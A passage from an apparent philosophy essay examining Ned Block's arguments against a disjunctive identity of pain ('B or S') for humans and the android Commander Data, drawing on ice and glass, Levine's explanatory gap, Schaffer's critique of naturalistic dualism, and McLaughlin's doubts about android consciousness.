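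The question seems to be whether one explanation fits both processes if we change only the details. Iron freezes in much the same way as water: a cluster of atoms forms and grows, and the metal gives off latent heat at a fixed temperature. Glass hardens differently because no cluster has to form and the molecules just slow down. If this is what "fundamentally different" means, step 4 is secure but close to trivial. We prefer two explanations of hardening because no single explanation describes how both processes work.

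Whether a difference is fundamental also depends on what we want to explain. Glassy water, made by cooling the liquid at ordinary pressure, has a density of about 0.94 grams per cubic centimetre. Like ordinary ice, at 0.92, it is less dense than liquid water, at 1.00. In both ice and glassy water, hydrogen bonds connect each molecule to about four neighbours and keep the structure open, although only ice has a lattice that repeats across the whole sample. Ice and glassy water are therefore variants of one thing if we want to explain why hardened water is less dense than liquid water, but fundamentally different if we want to explain why ice melts at a definite temperature while glass softens gradually.

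Chemists can make both judgements because they know which features of a material affect its density and which affect how it melts. Nobody knows which features of B make it feel like pain, so someone could list thousands of differences between neurons and silicon chips and still not know whether they were like the differences between iron and water or those between ice and glass.

Block avoids this problem by stipulating that Data's realisers differ fundamentally from ours, whatever a fundamental difference turns out to be. He is entitled to define his example this way, and doing so makes step 5 true of Data. But the argument then applies only to creatures that differ from us as much as Data does, so it doesn't cover an android whose chips turned out to share with our brains whatever pattern of activity matters to pain.

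### Comparing one identity with two

We can now ask what each way of identifying hardening would explain. To avoid a circular definition of hardening, let the second disjunct be disordered arrest, in which molecules get stuck without forming a lattice.

| What we want to explain | One identity: solidification is lattice formation or disordered arrest | Two identities: freezing is lattice formation, and the hardening of glass is disordered arrest |
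|---|---|---|
| Why freezing water stays at 0 °C until it is all ice | The first disjunct explains it: the forming lattice gives off latent heat | Explained in the same way by the identity for freezing |
| Why molten glass has no single hardening temperature | The second disjunct explains it: the molecules slow down gradually, at a rate that depends on the cooling | Explained in the same way by the identity for glass |
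| Why water becomes a glass only if it cools extremely fast | Explained only if we treat the disjuncts as rival processes | Explained: molecules that slow down quickly enough get stuck before a lattice can grow |
| Why ice and glass both keep their shape | Not explained by the "or" | Explained separately for each; a general physical account, that molecules stay near fixed positions, covers both |

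The disjunctive identity doesn't give a wrong answer in any row, but it explains everything through one disjunct or the other, or through how they compete. Joining the two into a single property explains nothing more, so by the test of explanatory gain we have no reason to accept the disjunctive identity. The separate identities also suit the third row better because the explanation there depends on treating the processes as different.

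The corresponding comparison for pain starts from the assumption that Data is in pain and that his pain feels like ours.

| What we want to explain | One identity: pain is B or S | Two identities: human pain is B, and android pain is S |
|---|---|---|
| Why injury makes a human being moan | The first disjunct explains it through what causes B and what B causes | Explained in the same way by the identity for human pain |
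| Why injury makes Data moan | The second disjunct explains it through what causes S and what S causes | Explained in the same way by the identity for android pain |
| Why pains at random intervals make people anxious but may not affect Data in this way | Explained by the different connections of B and S | Explained in the same way |
| Why B goes with pain in people and S goes with pain in Data | Each is a way of having the one property that is pain | Each is the kind of pain that the creature has |
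| Why the two pains feel alike | Implies that both creatures have the same property, but nothing about B and S accounts for the likeness | Not explained |

In the first three rows, the disjunction again explains nothing beyond what its disjuncts explain separately. Kim's proposal to reduce pain separately in each kind of creature amounts to accepting the two identities, and judging by these rows, it does as well as the single identity. The options are closer to equal in the fourth row, since each removes the question of why a correlation holds by denying that there are two things to correlate. The last row raises a problem for the comparison with hardening.

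### Twin water and the shared feeling

If chemists decided to call only crystals solid, they would need another word for glass, but they wouldn't leave anything unexplained. Ice and glass would both still keep their shape because their molecules stay near fixed positions. We can drop the shared label because we can describe everything the two have in common without it.

Block contrasts water with pain. Twin-water, the liquid on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, isn't water because its make-up is different. But for a phenomenal realist, if something "feels like phenomenality, it is phenomenality", even if it isn't physical.

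The cases differ in how we use the two concepts. We use "water" to pick out whatever has the same underlying nature as the water around us, so twin-water's different nature is enough to exclude it. On the realist's view, we use "pain" to pick out a feeling. As naturalists, we should expect that feeling to have a scientific nature, but if two feelings are alike and their physical natures differ, we can't conclude that one of them isn't a feeling of that sort.

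We also can't settle the matter by deciding how to use a word, as we can with heavy water (D2O), in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary kind. Block thinks the way we use the word "water" doesn't settle whether heavy water is a kind of water, so we are free to define "water" to include it or leave it out. Once we have decided, no question remains. If we define "pain" so that only creatures with B can be in pain, then Data is not in pain, but we can still ask whether what he has feels the same as what we have. Block compares this to inventing the word "Tuesdayconsciousness" for consciousness that occurs on a Tuesday. We could still ask whether it feels any different from consciousness on a Thursday.

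This makes it hard for a realist to treat the two separate identities as a complete alternative to the disjunction. Let Q be the way both the human's pain and Data's pain feel. By the multiple-realisation argument, Q is neither B nor S, because each creature has Q without the other's state. So neither "human pain is B" nor "android pain is S" can be a claim about what Q is. At most, they identify narrower properties, such as being in pain in the way humans are.

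Someone who accepts both of these identities still has to say what Q is. The same reasoning shows that being solid is neither having a lattice nor being a glass, but with solids we have two good answers. We can drop the general word, or give the general physical account of why solids keep their shape. Someone who is both a realist and a naturalist about Data's pain can give neither answer. As a realist, she can't get rid of a shared feeling by dropping the word for it, and the stipulations leave no physical account general enough to cover both creatures without a list. She could say that Q is the role common sense assigns to pain, but then she would be giving up the disjunction for a different theory.

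The parallel is weakest here because it is supposed to favour two identities over one, and two identities can't account for what the shared feeling is. This doesn't support the disjunctive identity, since listing B and S together doesn't explain why the two creatures should feel alike. Accepting the disjunction therefore leaves a realist hardly better able to explain the likeness than rejecting it. Block can drop the claim that we should prefer the two identities as an account of Q and still hold that we don't have enough reason to believe the disjunctive one.

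### Differences in what the states do

A critic might also say that we distinguish freezing from the hardening of glass because they behave differently, not because of what happens to the molecules, whereas human pain and Data's pain have the same role. Block anticipates this objection and concedes that freezing and hardening differ in function "in all sorts of fine-grained ways", but he replies that Data's states and ours do too. Data's states match ours only superficially, so we can presume that they work differently in other respects.

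The reply restores only part of the parallel, because many of the differences between freezing and the hardening of glass are not fine-grained. Ice melts at a definite temperature, while hot glass passes through a long soft stage, which glassblowers relied on for centuries before anyone knew about lattices. Data's pain, however, is like ours in everything people ordinarily know about pain. So if we separate freezing from hardening partly because of obvious differences in behaviour, we have less reason to separate the two pains.

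The example of jade lends Block some support, since mineralogists distinguished jadeite from nephrite even though the two are superficially alike. But jade is a nominal kind, and a realist thinks two pains share a deeper likeness than jadeite and nephrite do.

The fine-grained differences might make Data's pain feel different from ours. If so, the two creatures don't share the feeling, and we don't need an identity that covers both. If the pains feel the same despite the differences, we have a reason to explain their effects separately, but no reason to think that there are two feelings. Block says something similar in his reply to Bechtel and Mundale, where he calls a difference in the role of pain irrelevant as long as the other creature really is in pain. His two positions are consistent, since there he is asking whether pain could be B alone, and here he is asking which identities scientists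 prefer. But his earlier point limits how much the fine-grained differences can support the parallel.

### Lacking a reason and being false

Block uses the glass example to argue that, whether or not disjunctivism is true, "we could have no good reason to believe it". The example by itself supports a weaker conclusion. Scientists don't accept a disjunctive identity merely because it covers two fundamentally different processes that each explain their own effects. So even if Data is in pain, the fact that B explains what human pain does and S explains what Data's pain does is no reason to believe that pain is "B or S".

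To get from there to the stronger claim, Block needs two further assumptions. The first is that we can support an identity of this kind only through what it helps to explain, which is his general view of theoretical identities. The second is that the disjunction will never explain anything that its disjuncts don't explain separately. The stipulations about Data make the second assumption likely, because they rule out any nondisjunctive physical similarity between B and S that a future theory might find. The glass example illustrates this assumption but can't establish it for a property as poorly understood as pain.

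None of this is evidence that the disjunctive identity is false. Block insists that he has shown disjunctivism to be "epistemically defective", meaning that our grounds for believing it are flawed. A physicalist who inferred that pain is not "B or S", and then that Data can't be in pain, would be treating the lack of a reason to believe something as a reason to disbelieve it. Similarly, having no reason to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even doesn't make it likely to be odd.

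Inference to the best explanation does not close this gap. If we accept the best explanation because it is likely to be true, we can conclude that a rival is likely to be false only when the two can't both be true. Here all three identities can be true together. Human pain could be B, android pain could be S, and the feeling they share could be the property of having one or the other. A scientist who accepts the first two identities has no evidence against the third, though she has no use for it in explaining what either creature does.

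## The questions a disjunctive identity would close

Anyone who accepts an identity also accepts that certain questions have no answer. When Block's historians learn that Twain was Clemens, they can stop asking what kept the two men in the same city, because the question assumed there were two men.

Block objects that the disjunctive identity would close a question that a phenomenal realist wants to keep open. Suppose Commander Data's pain feels like ours. We can ask why he shares this feeling, when his state S might have felt like an itch or like nothing at all. But if pain is the property of being in B or S, being in S is one of the two ways of being in pain, and there is nothing more to find out.

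1. If pain is the property of having B or S, then nothing answers the question of why Data shares this feeling with us, and not another feeling or none.
2. A phenomenal realist has no ground for rational belief that nothing answers this question.
3. If she had a ground for rational belief in the identity, she would also have one for believing what plainly follows from it.
4. So she has no ground for rational belief that pain is the property of having B or S.

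Block uses "ground for rational belief" to mean support that is stronger than a mere reason to believe something but weaker than certainty. He thinks it is strong enough for knowledge. He doesn't state line 3, but the objection seems to need it. He defends line 2 by pointing out that we might search for an answer and find nothing remotely plausible, which is different from learning that there is no answer.

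Line 2 is hard to assess on its own. A chemist who knew only that water and H2O always occur together would have no reason to think it pointless to ask why. She would get one by discovering how much the identity explains. So giving up a question is a loss, but a good enough explanation can make up for it. Block presents the objection as separate from his point about glass and ice, but it seems to depend on that point. The disjunctive identity explains almost nothing that its disjuncts don't explain separately, so a realist who accepts it gives up the question and gets very little in return.

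### Whether the objection proves too much

The ordinary identity "pain is B" would also close the question of why B feels like pain, and not like an itch or like nothing. Block calls this the Hard Problem of consciousness. T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist, thought it was as mysterious for irritated nerves to produce consciousness as for a genie to appear when Aladdin rubs his lamp.

A physicalist can reply that we might as well ask why H2O is the chemical basis of water and not of gasoline. Block agrees that nobody can explain a genuine identity, but he finds the reply unsatisfactory because "pain is B" is at least as puzzling as the correlation it replaces. If a physicalist should reject every identity that closes a question people find open, she should also reject "pain is B", and would then have no identity even for human pain.

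Block's position is consistent because he doesn't claim that we already have good grounds for believing that pain is B. He thinks further work could make such an identity less puzzling. We can't explain why an identity is true, but we can sometimes explain how it *could* be true by showing how two concepts pick out one thing. Before Einstein, physicists couldn't understand how the concepts of mass and energy could do this. Block thinks we are in a similar position with our subjective concept of an experience and a neuroscientist's objective one. Following Thomas Nagel, he says we have no idea how causal chains from the two concepts could lead back to the same phenomenon.

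Block doesn't ask whether this approach could also help the disjunctivist, who seems worse off. Humans get their subjective concept of pain from their own pains, each of which is a case of B. If we traced the concept back to its source, we would find B and never S. The disjunctivist would still have to explain why the concept covers S. She could say that it covers whatever feels the same, but we wanted to know why S feels the same.

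### Levine's gappy identities

Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983 for our failure to understand why a physical state should go with a particular experience. In his book *Purple Haze* (2001), he agrees that it generally makes no sense to ask for an explanation of an identity. Morris quotes his remark that "things are what they are; there is no sense in explaining that". Levine thinks people who seem to be asking for one are really asking how a single thing can have such different properties. If you meet a grown man whom you last saw as a little boy twenty years ago, you may be amazed that he is the same person, but your amazement is about how one person could have been so different at different times.

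Levine makes an exception for identities between experiences and physical states. He calls these identities "gappy" and concedes that we can intelligibly ask for an explanation of them. In Block's account, Levine's reason is that our concepts of the experience and the physical state work differently. A descriptive concept refers blindly to whatever fits its description, whereas the concept of pain that we get by feeling pain gives us a much more substantive idea of what it refers to.

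Block's counterexample is that orange is yellowish red. We can think of both orange and yellowish red by imagining the colour, so both concepts can be as substantive as our concept of pain. Yet the identity leaves nothing to explain. To make the case more like "pain is B", Block also considers someone who imagines orange but thinks of yellowish red only in words. Only one concept is then substantive, and there is still no explanatory gap.

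The example shows that a substantive concept isn't enough to make an identity gappy, but some identities may still be gappy, and Levine could probably repair his account. When we imagine orange, we can see that it is somewhat red and somewhat yellow, so we can tell from the image why the description fits. Nothing about how pain feels suggests an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. Levine could say that an identity is gappy when one concept is substantive and what it reveals gives no hint of the other side of the identity.

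It is less clear how much the notion of a gappy identity can explain, a worry David Chalmers raises in a set of slides titled *Joe Levine's Purple Haze*. Philosophers often discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically like us but have no experiences. Chalmers compares them with "water-zombies", cases where all the physical facts are as they are here but there is no water. Levine holds that neither story contains a formal contradiction. Adding the identity of water with H2O makes the water story contradictory, whereas only a gappy identity would do the same for the zombie story. Chalmers points out that many people argue in the opposite direction, from the conceivability of zombies to the existence of a gap.

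Morris objects to the assumption behind the exception, arguing that it makes sense to ask for explanations of ordinary identities too. Levine takes gappiness as a challenge to physicalism because he thinks the best explanation of why the question makes sense is that the experience and the physical state are distinct. If Morris is right, the fact that the question makes sense is no special sign of distinctness. Levine would have to show that we can ask questions about pain and B that we can't ask about water and H2O.

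Whoever is right, gappiness doesn't distinguish the disjunctive identity from the ordinary one. If the ordinary identity "pain is B" is gappy, so is the disjunctive identity "pain is B or S". An objection to the disjunctive identity in particular must therefore rest on something else.

### Which states belong on the list

In a note about multiple realisation, Block says that what matters is whether "unitary properties at the realizer level" explain the resemblances between creatures. We can use this remark, though Block doesn't, to distinguish between the questions that different identities let us dismiss.

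Suppose two people have each burned a finger, and their pains feel alike. If pain is brain state B, the pains feel alike because both people have B, although the identity doesn't tell us why B is pain. Neuroscientists could discover that both people have B without knowing how the burns felt.

A second android might have a pattern of hydraulic pressure, T, that fills the pain role but feels like nothing. The disjunctivist's list then includes B and S but leaves out T, and we can ask why. She can reply that pain is B or S, and T is neither. This is true if her identity claim is true, but a believer in any other list could give the same kind of reply. If engineers had ten different android designs, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists that included B and some, all or none of the androids' states, each corresponding to a possible identity.

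A disjunctivist could object that the brain-state theorist also has a list, though with only one entry. Other neural states aren't pain, and "pain is B" doesn't explain why B is on the list and they aren't. This seems right, so neither theorist explains why any physical state is pain. But the disjunctivist also leaves unexplained what S and B share that T lacks. The brain-state theorist doesn't have this problem, because every state she counts as pain is a case of B.

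The difference also matters for new cases. If B is an oscillation at a certain rate, a brain-state theorist knows to compare other states with it by rate, even if she doesn't know whether a slightly slower oscillation is painful. The disjunctivist has two unlike examples and no indication of which features matter. T might resemble B in its timing and S in its wiring, and neither resemblance need be relevant to pain.

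Some identities leave open the question of what unites a list, though she might say that hers makes the question senseless. The prime numbers below ten are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and we can sensibly ask why 7 is on this list and 9 isn't. The answer is that 9 is divisible by 3. Morris makes the related point that some necessary truths have explanations, since mathematical truths are necessary and mathematicians explain some of them. So Block may go too far in saying that the disjunctive identity commits us to the view that there is no answer.

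That wouldn't help the disjunctivist much. We can explain which numbers are on the list of primes because we understand what being prime is without the list. The stipulations about Data leave no physical property that could explain why B and S are in the disjunction. If it makes sense to ask why they are, she has no answer, and if it doesn't, she has to accept that nothing unites the two states except that both are pain.

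### Whether dualism offers an answer

Block asks why a phenomenal realist should accept a form of physicalism on which her question is illegitimate, when a nonphysicalist view "holds out some hope for an answer". Physicalism is only her default view, so she can give it up. Block doesn't say what the answer would be, but Chalmers, in *Naturalistic dualism*, describes a kind of theory that could provide one. It would explain experience using basic principles about how experience depends on physical features of the world, much as physicists explain phenomena using basic laws. On such a theory, pain is a further property that accompanies both B and S. Data and the human feel alike because they share this property, and a law of nature explains why creatures in their physical states have it.

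Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, argues that there are no fundamental laws of this kind. Such a law would have the form "anything in this physical state has this mental property". He has no objection to putting a mental property in a fundamental law, since a dualist obviously would. His objection is to the physical states that the dualist has to put there. In condensed form, the argument runs:

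1. The physical state in a fundamental law has to be sufficiently natural, so it can't be a higher-level or widely disjunctive state.
2. It also has to go with human experiences in the right way, because the dualist wants to explain the correlations we find in human beings.
3. No physical state meets both conditions.
4. So no physical state can play the part that the dualist's fundamental laws require, and there are no such laws.

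Line 1 is based partly on how physicists treat their own laws. John von Neumann proposed a version of quantum mechanics with one law for how physical systems normally change and another for what happens when someone makes a measurement. Schaffer says it is now widely agreed that measurement has no place in a fundamental law, partly because it is a higher-level process. The same objection applies to a fundamental law about activity in the visual cortex, which is also a higher-level process.

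Line 3 follows because both candidates are unsuitable. B is a neural state, so it is too high-level. The dualist could replace it with a list of all the arrangements of particles that amount to having B, but these are so numerous and varied that the list is widely disjunctive. The problem therefore arises even if we consider only human pain. Schaffer says in a note that including the pains of molluscs, Martians and machines would "merely widen the disjunctivity".

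He considers four ways out for the dualist, all of which he finds costly:

- **Relaxing the condition on laws.** She could allow higher-level or widely disjunctive states in fundamental laws, which goes against standard accounts of what such laws are like.
- **Starting with particles.** She could propose, for example, that anything with unit negative charge feels pain. This law covers electrons but not people, so she would need further principles about how the experiences of particles combine into ours.
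- **Starting with information.** She could treat bits of information as the basic constituents of physics and connect experience with a measure of how a system integrates information. But such a measure is a complicated feature of many bits together, so it is still too high-level.
- **Using many laws.** She could have a separate law for every arrangement of particles. There would then be an enormous number of fundamental laws, and the arrangements would have "nothing in common but the contingency of a common effect".

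A dualist who proposes many laws comes close to the disjunctivist. In a simple case, one law connects B with pain, another connects S with pain, and no law connects T with pain. The dualist can only cite these laws to explain why S produces pain and T doesn't. Her laws cover the same states as the disjunctivist's list, and if the laws are fundamental, nothing deeper explains why they cover those states.

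The dualist could hope to find a single, deeper law that covers both B and S. By Schaffer's argument, such a law would need a unified physical property that B and S share and T lacks. But if there were such a property, a physicalist could identify pain with it and drop the disjunction. The stipulations about Data leave no reason to expect one. So on the question of which states belong on the list, the dualist seems to have no more reason for the hope Block mentions than the physicalist does.

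The dualist can explain more simply what Data and the human share, because she takes pain to be a single property, while the disjunctivist can say only that each has one of two unlike states. The dualist also leaves her question open, as Block's realist wanted. Morris observes that we can sensibly ask why a law holds even when we see no way to explain it. But leaving the question open isn't much of an advantage if we have no idea what would answer it.

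The disjunctivist has a different advantage, because Schaffer's condition on fundamental laws doesn't apply to identities. Water can be H2O even though water isn't fundamental, and pain could be a neural state in the same way. Schaffer favours the view that physical facts ground mental ones, partly because grounding can connect one higher-level property with another. But he thinks both this view and dualism have trouble reducing the connections between mind and brain to a few simple principles. He suggests that a physicalist who believes in identities may do better, since there may just be "various identities strewn through nature".

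If identities can simply be strewn through nature, "pain is B or S" could be one of them, but so could any of the other 1,023 possibilities on the list. Schaffer's argument gives the realist a reason to doubt that dualism would answer her question, but no reason to believe the disjunctive identity. Block had already said that even if we came to find dualism unacceptable, our reason for accepting the disjunction would not amount to a ground for rational belief. A physicalist can also avoid the disjunction by denying that Data feels pain, and Schaffer's argument has no bearing on whether Data does.

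## How anyone could know that an artificial state belongs in the disjunction

When Commander Data is in state S, his chips do what our neurons do when we are in pain, but that isn't enough to put S on the disjunctivist's list. The hydraulic state T also fills the pain role, and we supposed that it feels like nothing. S belongs on the list only if Data feels pain when he is in S, and whether androids feel pain is the question at issue.

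1. We can have a ground for believing that pain is the property of having B or S only if we have a ground for believing that S constitutes pain in Data.
2. If S constitutes pain in Data, then Data is in pain when he has S.
3. So we can have a ground for believing the identity only if we have a ground for believing that Data feels pain.
4. So unless something else tells us that Data feels pain, we can't use the identity to find out.

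Most scientific identities don't have this problem. Chemists established that water is H2O from samples on Earth, so an astronomer who detects H2O on a distant moon can conclude that there is water there. If neuroscientists established that pain is B, they could likewise look for B in an octopus. But looking for "B or S" in Data just means looking for S, and we would find S whether or not he felt anything.

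A disjunctivist might accept together that S is pain and that pain is B or S, as chemists do when they decide that water is H2O and that the two are always in the same place. But we should believe such claims only if they help explain something. S already explains why Data moans, so adding these claims tells us nothing more about his behaviour.

Block traces the difficulty to the fact that a science of consciousness has to start with human beings and animals with similar nervous systems as its examples. A physicalist theory that covered other creatures would have to use them as examples too, but scientists can't do that without already knowing that those creatures are conscious.

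### Four premises

Block thinks we lack something besides evidence about Data. He starts from four premises, in which "a ground of rational belief" again means support strong enough for knowledge but weaker than certainty.

1. We have no reason to believe that all the possible realisations of our superficial functional organisation, and nothing else, share some deep physical property. Nor do we have any reason to believe that a merely superficial isomorph such as Data is impossible.
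2. A creature's superficial functional equivalence to us is a reason to think it conscious, but further discoveries can cancel that reason.
3. A fundamentally different physical make-up is not, by itself, a ground of rational belief that a creature lacks consciousness.
4. We have no conception of what would give us a ground of rational belief that a creature like Data is conscious, or that he isn't.

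Under the third premise, silicon chips are *a* reason for doubt, but not a strong enough one. The fourth premise describes a question for which we don't know what evidence to look for, as in Data's case. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested calling such questions "meta-inaccessible". The question of what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday is different, because although nobody knows the answer, we know what sort of thing would tell us, such as a letter from his mother.

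The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Block doesn't derive from the others. He says he has nothing he is happy to call an argument for it, and hopes readers will come to find it obvious. He also limits it to the present, allowing that we may one day acquire the conception we lack, whereas Colin McGinn claims to know already that the answer is beyond human understanding. A single convincing proposal for testing Data would therefore refute Block's premise.

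John Searle holds that it is an empirical question whether a machine, even one made of beer cans, has causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. Block agrees that we can't settle this by reasoning alone, but asks how anyone would test it. Searle suggested in conversation that if he were the machine, he would know from his own point of view whether he was conscious. That may be true, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to test the machine.

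### How a reason can give way

Block's second premise concerns a discovery that leaves us certain that a creature is functionally equivalent to us but less confident that it is conscious. This is stranger than finding that an English voice in the next room comes from a recording. In that case, we lose our reason to think that anyone in there is conscious because we lose our reason to think that anyone is there.

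His example is the android in which the state that regulates our pituitary gland plays the role of pain. The example assumes that our conscious brain processes differ in kind from unconscious ones such as the regulation of blood pressure, which can continue in people in an irreversible vegetative coma. Discovering that the android works this way would weaken our reason for thinking that it feels pain, though a deflationist about pain has to deny this. The discovery wouldn't prove that the android feels nothing, because the same state might contribute to an experience in a different setting.

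The stipulations about Data exclude this particular discovery, but they still reduce our confidence that he is conscious. Block says that people who met Data would reasonably be sure he was conscious, but would lose this justification when they learned that he isn't human.

Block, following Elliott Sober, finds it plausible that we conclude other people are conscious by inferring a common cause. If two students hand in identical essays, we suspect that they copied from the same source. Similarly, if other people behave as we do, we suppose that the same sort of thing produces their behaviour. But evidence of different causes undermines this reasoning, and the android Data has different machinery from ours and shares no ancestors with us.

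Some physical differences matter less. Stephen White asked how we could know that creatures with brains like ours but different DNA are conscious. Block thinks science might answer this. Genetic engineers might make a virus that replaced the DNA in adults' cells, and the people who caught it might notice no change in their experience. Neuroscientists might also find that the brain activity underlying consciousness continued as before.

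In a similar experiment, surgeons would replace a patient's B with S. The patient would still say that her injuries hurt, but she would say so whether or not they did, because S has the effects that everyone expects of pain. The second kind of evidence would be missing, because the operation removes the activity that continued in the people with new DNA.

### From like effects to like causes

Pain makes us moan, and something makes Data moan in the same circumstances. A critic might infer that pain makes Data moan too, and add that anyone who rejects this inference must think pain makes no difference to what we do.

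Block answers by comparing two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other moving fluid. The hydraulic computer would stop if we drained its fluid, but we can't infer from this that the electronic one contains fluid. Nor does the electronic computer's lack of fluid show that the fluid does nothing in the hydraulic one. In the same way, pain could be what makes us moan even if something painless makes Data moan.

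The reply refutes the inference, but the comparison doesn't favour either view about Data. The two computers compute the same things, but different things flow through them. Data may lack pain if pain is like the fluid, but he has it if pain is like the computation. A functionalist will choose the second comparison, and a phenomenal realist can't rule it out. She can only say that we can't tell from Data's moans which comparison is right.

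### Joining two brains

Suppose surgeons connect a woman's brain to Data's, and she has the experience of seeing through his eyes. Block grants that this may be evidence that Data is conscious, but doesn't think it is a ground for rational belief. If Data were a zombie, the woman's brain might supply whatever his brain lacked. A guard who watches a car park through a security camera has visual experiences that depend on the camera, but nobody concludes that the camera has them too.

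Pain raises the same difficulty. If someone burns Data's hand and the woman feels pain, the signals from his chips have presumably produced B in her brain, and she already knew how B feels. To learn about S, she would have to feel pain while S was active and B was not. Even then, we couldn't rely on her report, since S would make her report pain whether or not she felt any.

The experiment might not settle the matter even for the subject herself, although it is hard to believe that anyone could be wrong about being in severe pain. S would also tend to produce the *belief* that she was in pain, and Block's phenomenal realist allows that people can be mistaken about their own conscious states.

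### The laws of sensation

Barry Smith pressed Block to consider a more scientific test. Psychologists could discover the laws that govern human experience and then see whether Data's states obey them. One candidate relates the strength of a stimulus to how strong people judge it to be:

ψ = kIⁿ

Here, I is the physical intensity of the stimulus, ψ is the judged intensity, k is a constant that depends on the units, and n is an exponent that differs between senses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who made this power law famous in the 1950s, put the exponent for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark at about one third. Eight times as much light looks about twice as bright, because the cube root of eight is two. According to Block, the law also covers how full people's mouths feel as experimenters put in more wads of paper, and how labour pains vary with the size of the contractions.

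Few people know the power law, so Data's likeness to us doesn't guarantee that he obeys it. His judgements might instead follow a rule under which each doubling of the light adds one unit of brightness. Eight times as much light would then add three units, however bright the patch looked at first. If the power law holds for all conscious creatures, a Data who followed this other rule wouldn't be conscious. But the law may hold only for creatures with brains like ours.

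We don't know whether Data is conscious or whether the power law is a law of consciousness as such, and Block says we can't settle either question without the other. If we knew that Data was conscious, his judgements would show that the power law isn't such a law, and if we knew that it was, they would show that he isn't conscious.

Data also could not pass by obeying *all* the laws that hold for us. Two computers that compute the same things by different means still differ in speed and in how they react to humidity or magnetic fields. S works on different principles from B, so some laws are bound to differ too. We could find at most that Data obeys some of our laws, and we would have to know whether those were the ones that mattered.

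Studying people would help a little. If the power law also held for stimuli that people respond to without experiencing them, obeying it would be a poor sign of experience. But if a law held in people only when they were in pain, they would also have B whenever it held, so no experiment on people could show whether the law holds for anything that feels pain or only for things that have B.

Roger Shepard argued in unpublished lectures that we should expect any naturally evolved creature to obey the power law. Block points out that an artificial creature might not. Shepard's argument also seems to make obeying the law weaker evidence of experience, because if the law is useful for responding to the world, an engineer might build it into a machine for that reason, whether or not the machine had experiences.

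### A matching space of colours

If we ask Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, he will answer as we do. Our answers depend on a complicated set of relations among our colour experiences. Block argues that Data must have an internal space of states functionally equivalent to ours. He thinks that because we know our space from the inside, we have to take seriously the possibility that Data knows his from the inside too.

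He treats this only as a reason to keep the question open, which seems right. Paint-matching software can also place each colour in a three-dimensional space and calculate which pairs are closest. Data's space is far richer and connects to his memories, plans and conversation. But two things can share a structure and still differ in other ways, as a map and a city do, so the structure of Data's states doesn't settle whether they are experiences.

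Behaviour can sometimes reveal the mechanism behind it in surprising detail. In the nineteenth century, people noticed that an after-image has the complementary colour to whatever produced it, and that purple looks both red and blue while no colour looks both red and green. Before anyone had discovered the relevant physiology, scientists worked out from such observations that colour vision has two stages, in which three types of receptor feed two channels that each register a contrast between opposed colours. Block concludes that if Data behaves as we do, we have some reason to think that his colour vision shares an abstract structure with ours.

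This evidence is awkward for a disjunctivist to rely on, because the more it persuades us that Data has experiences like ours, the more it suggests that those experiences depend on the structure we share with him. We could then identify the experiences with that structure and would not need "B or S". Evidence from other similarities would have the same effect, because any similarity strong enough to show that Data feels pain would also be a candidate for what pain is.

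### Whether make-up outweighs function

Brian McLaughlin thinks we have good reason to say that Data isn't conscious. He argued this in a response to Block at a 2001 meeting and in a fuller reply published in 2003. In Block's summary, McLaughlin holds that functional similarity matters only as evidence of physical similarity. Babies and paralysed patients with Alzheimer's disease function very differently from us, but we don't doubt that they are conscious, because we have independent evidence that they are physically like us. If a robot functioned exactly like a baby, we would have little reason to think it conscious. So once we discover what Data is made of, his behaviour is no longer evidence that he feels anything.

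McLaughlin's objection concerns what Data is made of, not the fact that he is artificial. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose imagine scientists who build a human egg and sperm from basic molecules and produce a child called Art. Art would be an artefact, but he would be physically just like other children, and McLaughlin and Rose have no doubt that he would be conscious. They also accept that human beings are machines in a broad sense. But they think silicon and steel might be suitable for intelligence and not for feeling. They think butterflies can see colours without having visual experiences, so they don't expect us to be able to infer how a machine feels from what it can do.

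McLaughlin and Rose use robot babies and robot koalas against the view that, as a matter of natural law, creatures with exactly the same dispositions to behave are alike in consciousness. Engineers may soon be able to copy the behaviour of a newborn or a koala, since both do so little. McLaughlin and Rose say that the robots would feel nothing, although the newborn and the koala do. They don't fully defend this claim, and anyone undecided about whether the android Data is conscious will probably want a full defence. In any case, the example counts only against the view that sameness of behaviour is enough for sameness of consciousness. Data also resembles us in how his inner states cause one another, and McLaughlin and Rose leave that kind of likeness for another occasion.

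One of Block's two main replies to McLaughlin's original objection is that Data does share physical properties with us, including the disjunctive one, and that the objection doesn't rule out consciousness being such a property. This is logically right, but sharing "B or S" gives us no reason to think Data is conscious unless we already know that S is pain.

The other reply does more to weaken McLaughlin's case. We infer similar causes from similar effects, and a shared material make-up is only one possible cause. Block says that even if we find that Data's make-up differs from ours, the common cause could still be consciousness itself, whatever its physical basis. McLaughlin needs a reason to exclude this possibility, and the cases of the babies and the paralysed patient don't provide one. They show that physical similarity can support a belief in consciousness when functional similarity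 is slight, but it doesn't follow that a physical difference should outweigh functional similarity as extensive as Data's.

McLaughlin returned to the question in *Could an Android Be Sentient?* (2019), where he argues roughly as follows:

1. We could have a positive reason to extend what we know of our own consciousness to Data only if consciousness were the functional role known to common sense.
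2. Consciousness isn't that role.
3. So we have no positive reason to think Data conscious, and his radically different make-up is a basic reason to deny it.

McLaughlin supports line 2 partly with cases where a feeling seems to occur without its usual role. Some patients wake during surgery while a drug keeps them paralysed, and feel pain without being able to moan or pull away. People with total locked-in syndrome can't move at all. A functionalist can answer that much of the role remains, since the pain still causes distress and a wish for it to stop. McLaughlin replies that some cases involve hardly any such effects, such as a newborn whose autonomic system, which controls functions like heartbeat and sweating, is entirely shut down. But it is much less clear what that newborn feels.

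Functionalists can also borrow an idea from Sydney Shoemaker and ask what a state would do in a normally working body. The surgical patient's pain makes her moan when the drug wears off, so it was the sort of state that fills the role of pain even while she couldn't move.

Line 1 seems more doubtful than line 2. Filling the pain role could be evidence of pain without being pain, just as smoke is evidence of fire without being fire. The paralysed patients show at most that pain can occur without its full role. To undermine the evidence about Data, McLaughlin needs creatures that fill the role without being in pain. He thinks the people of China, linked by radio, would together be an example, but someone who is unsure about Data may well be unsure about them too.

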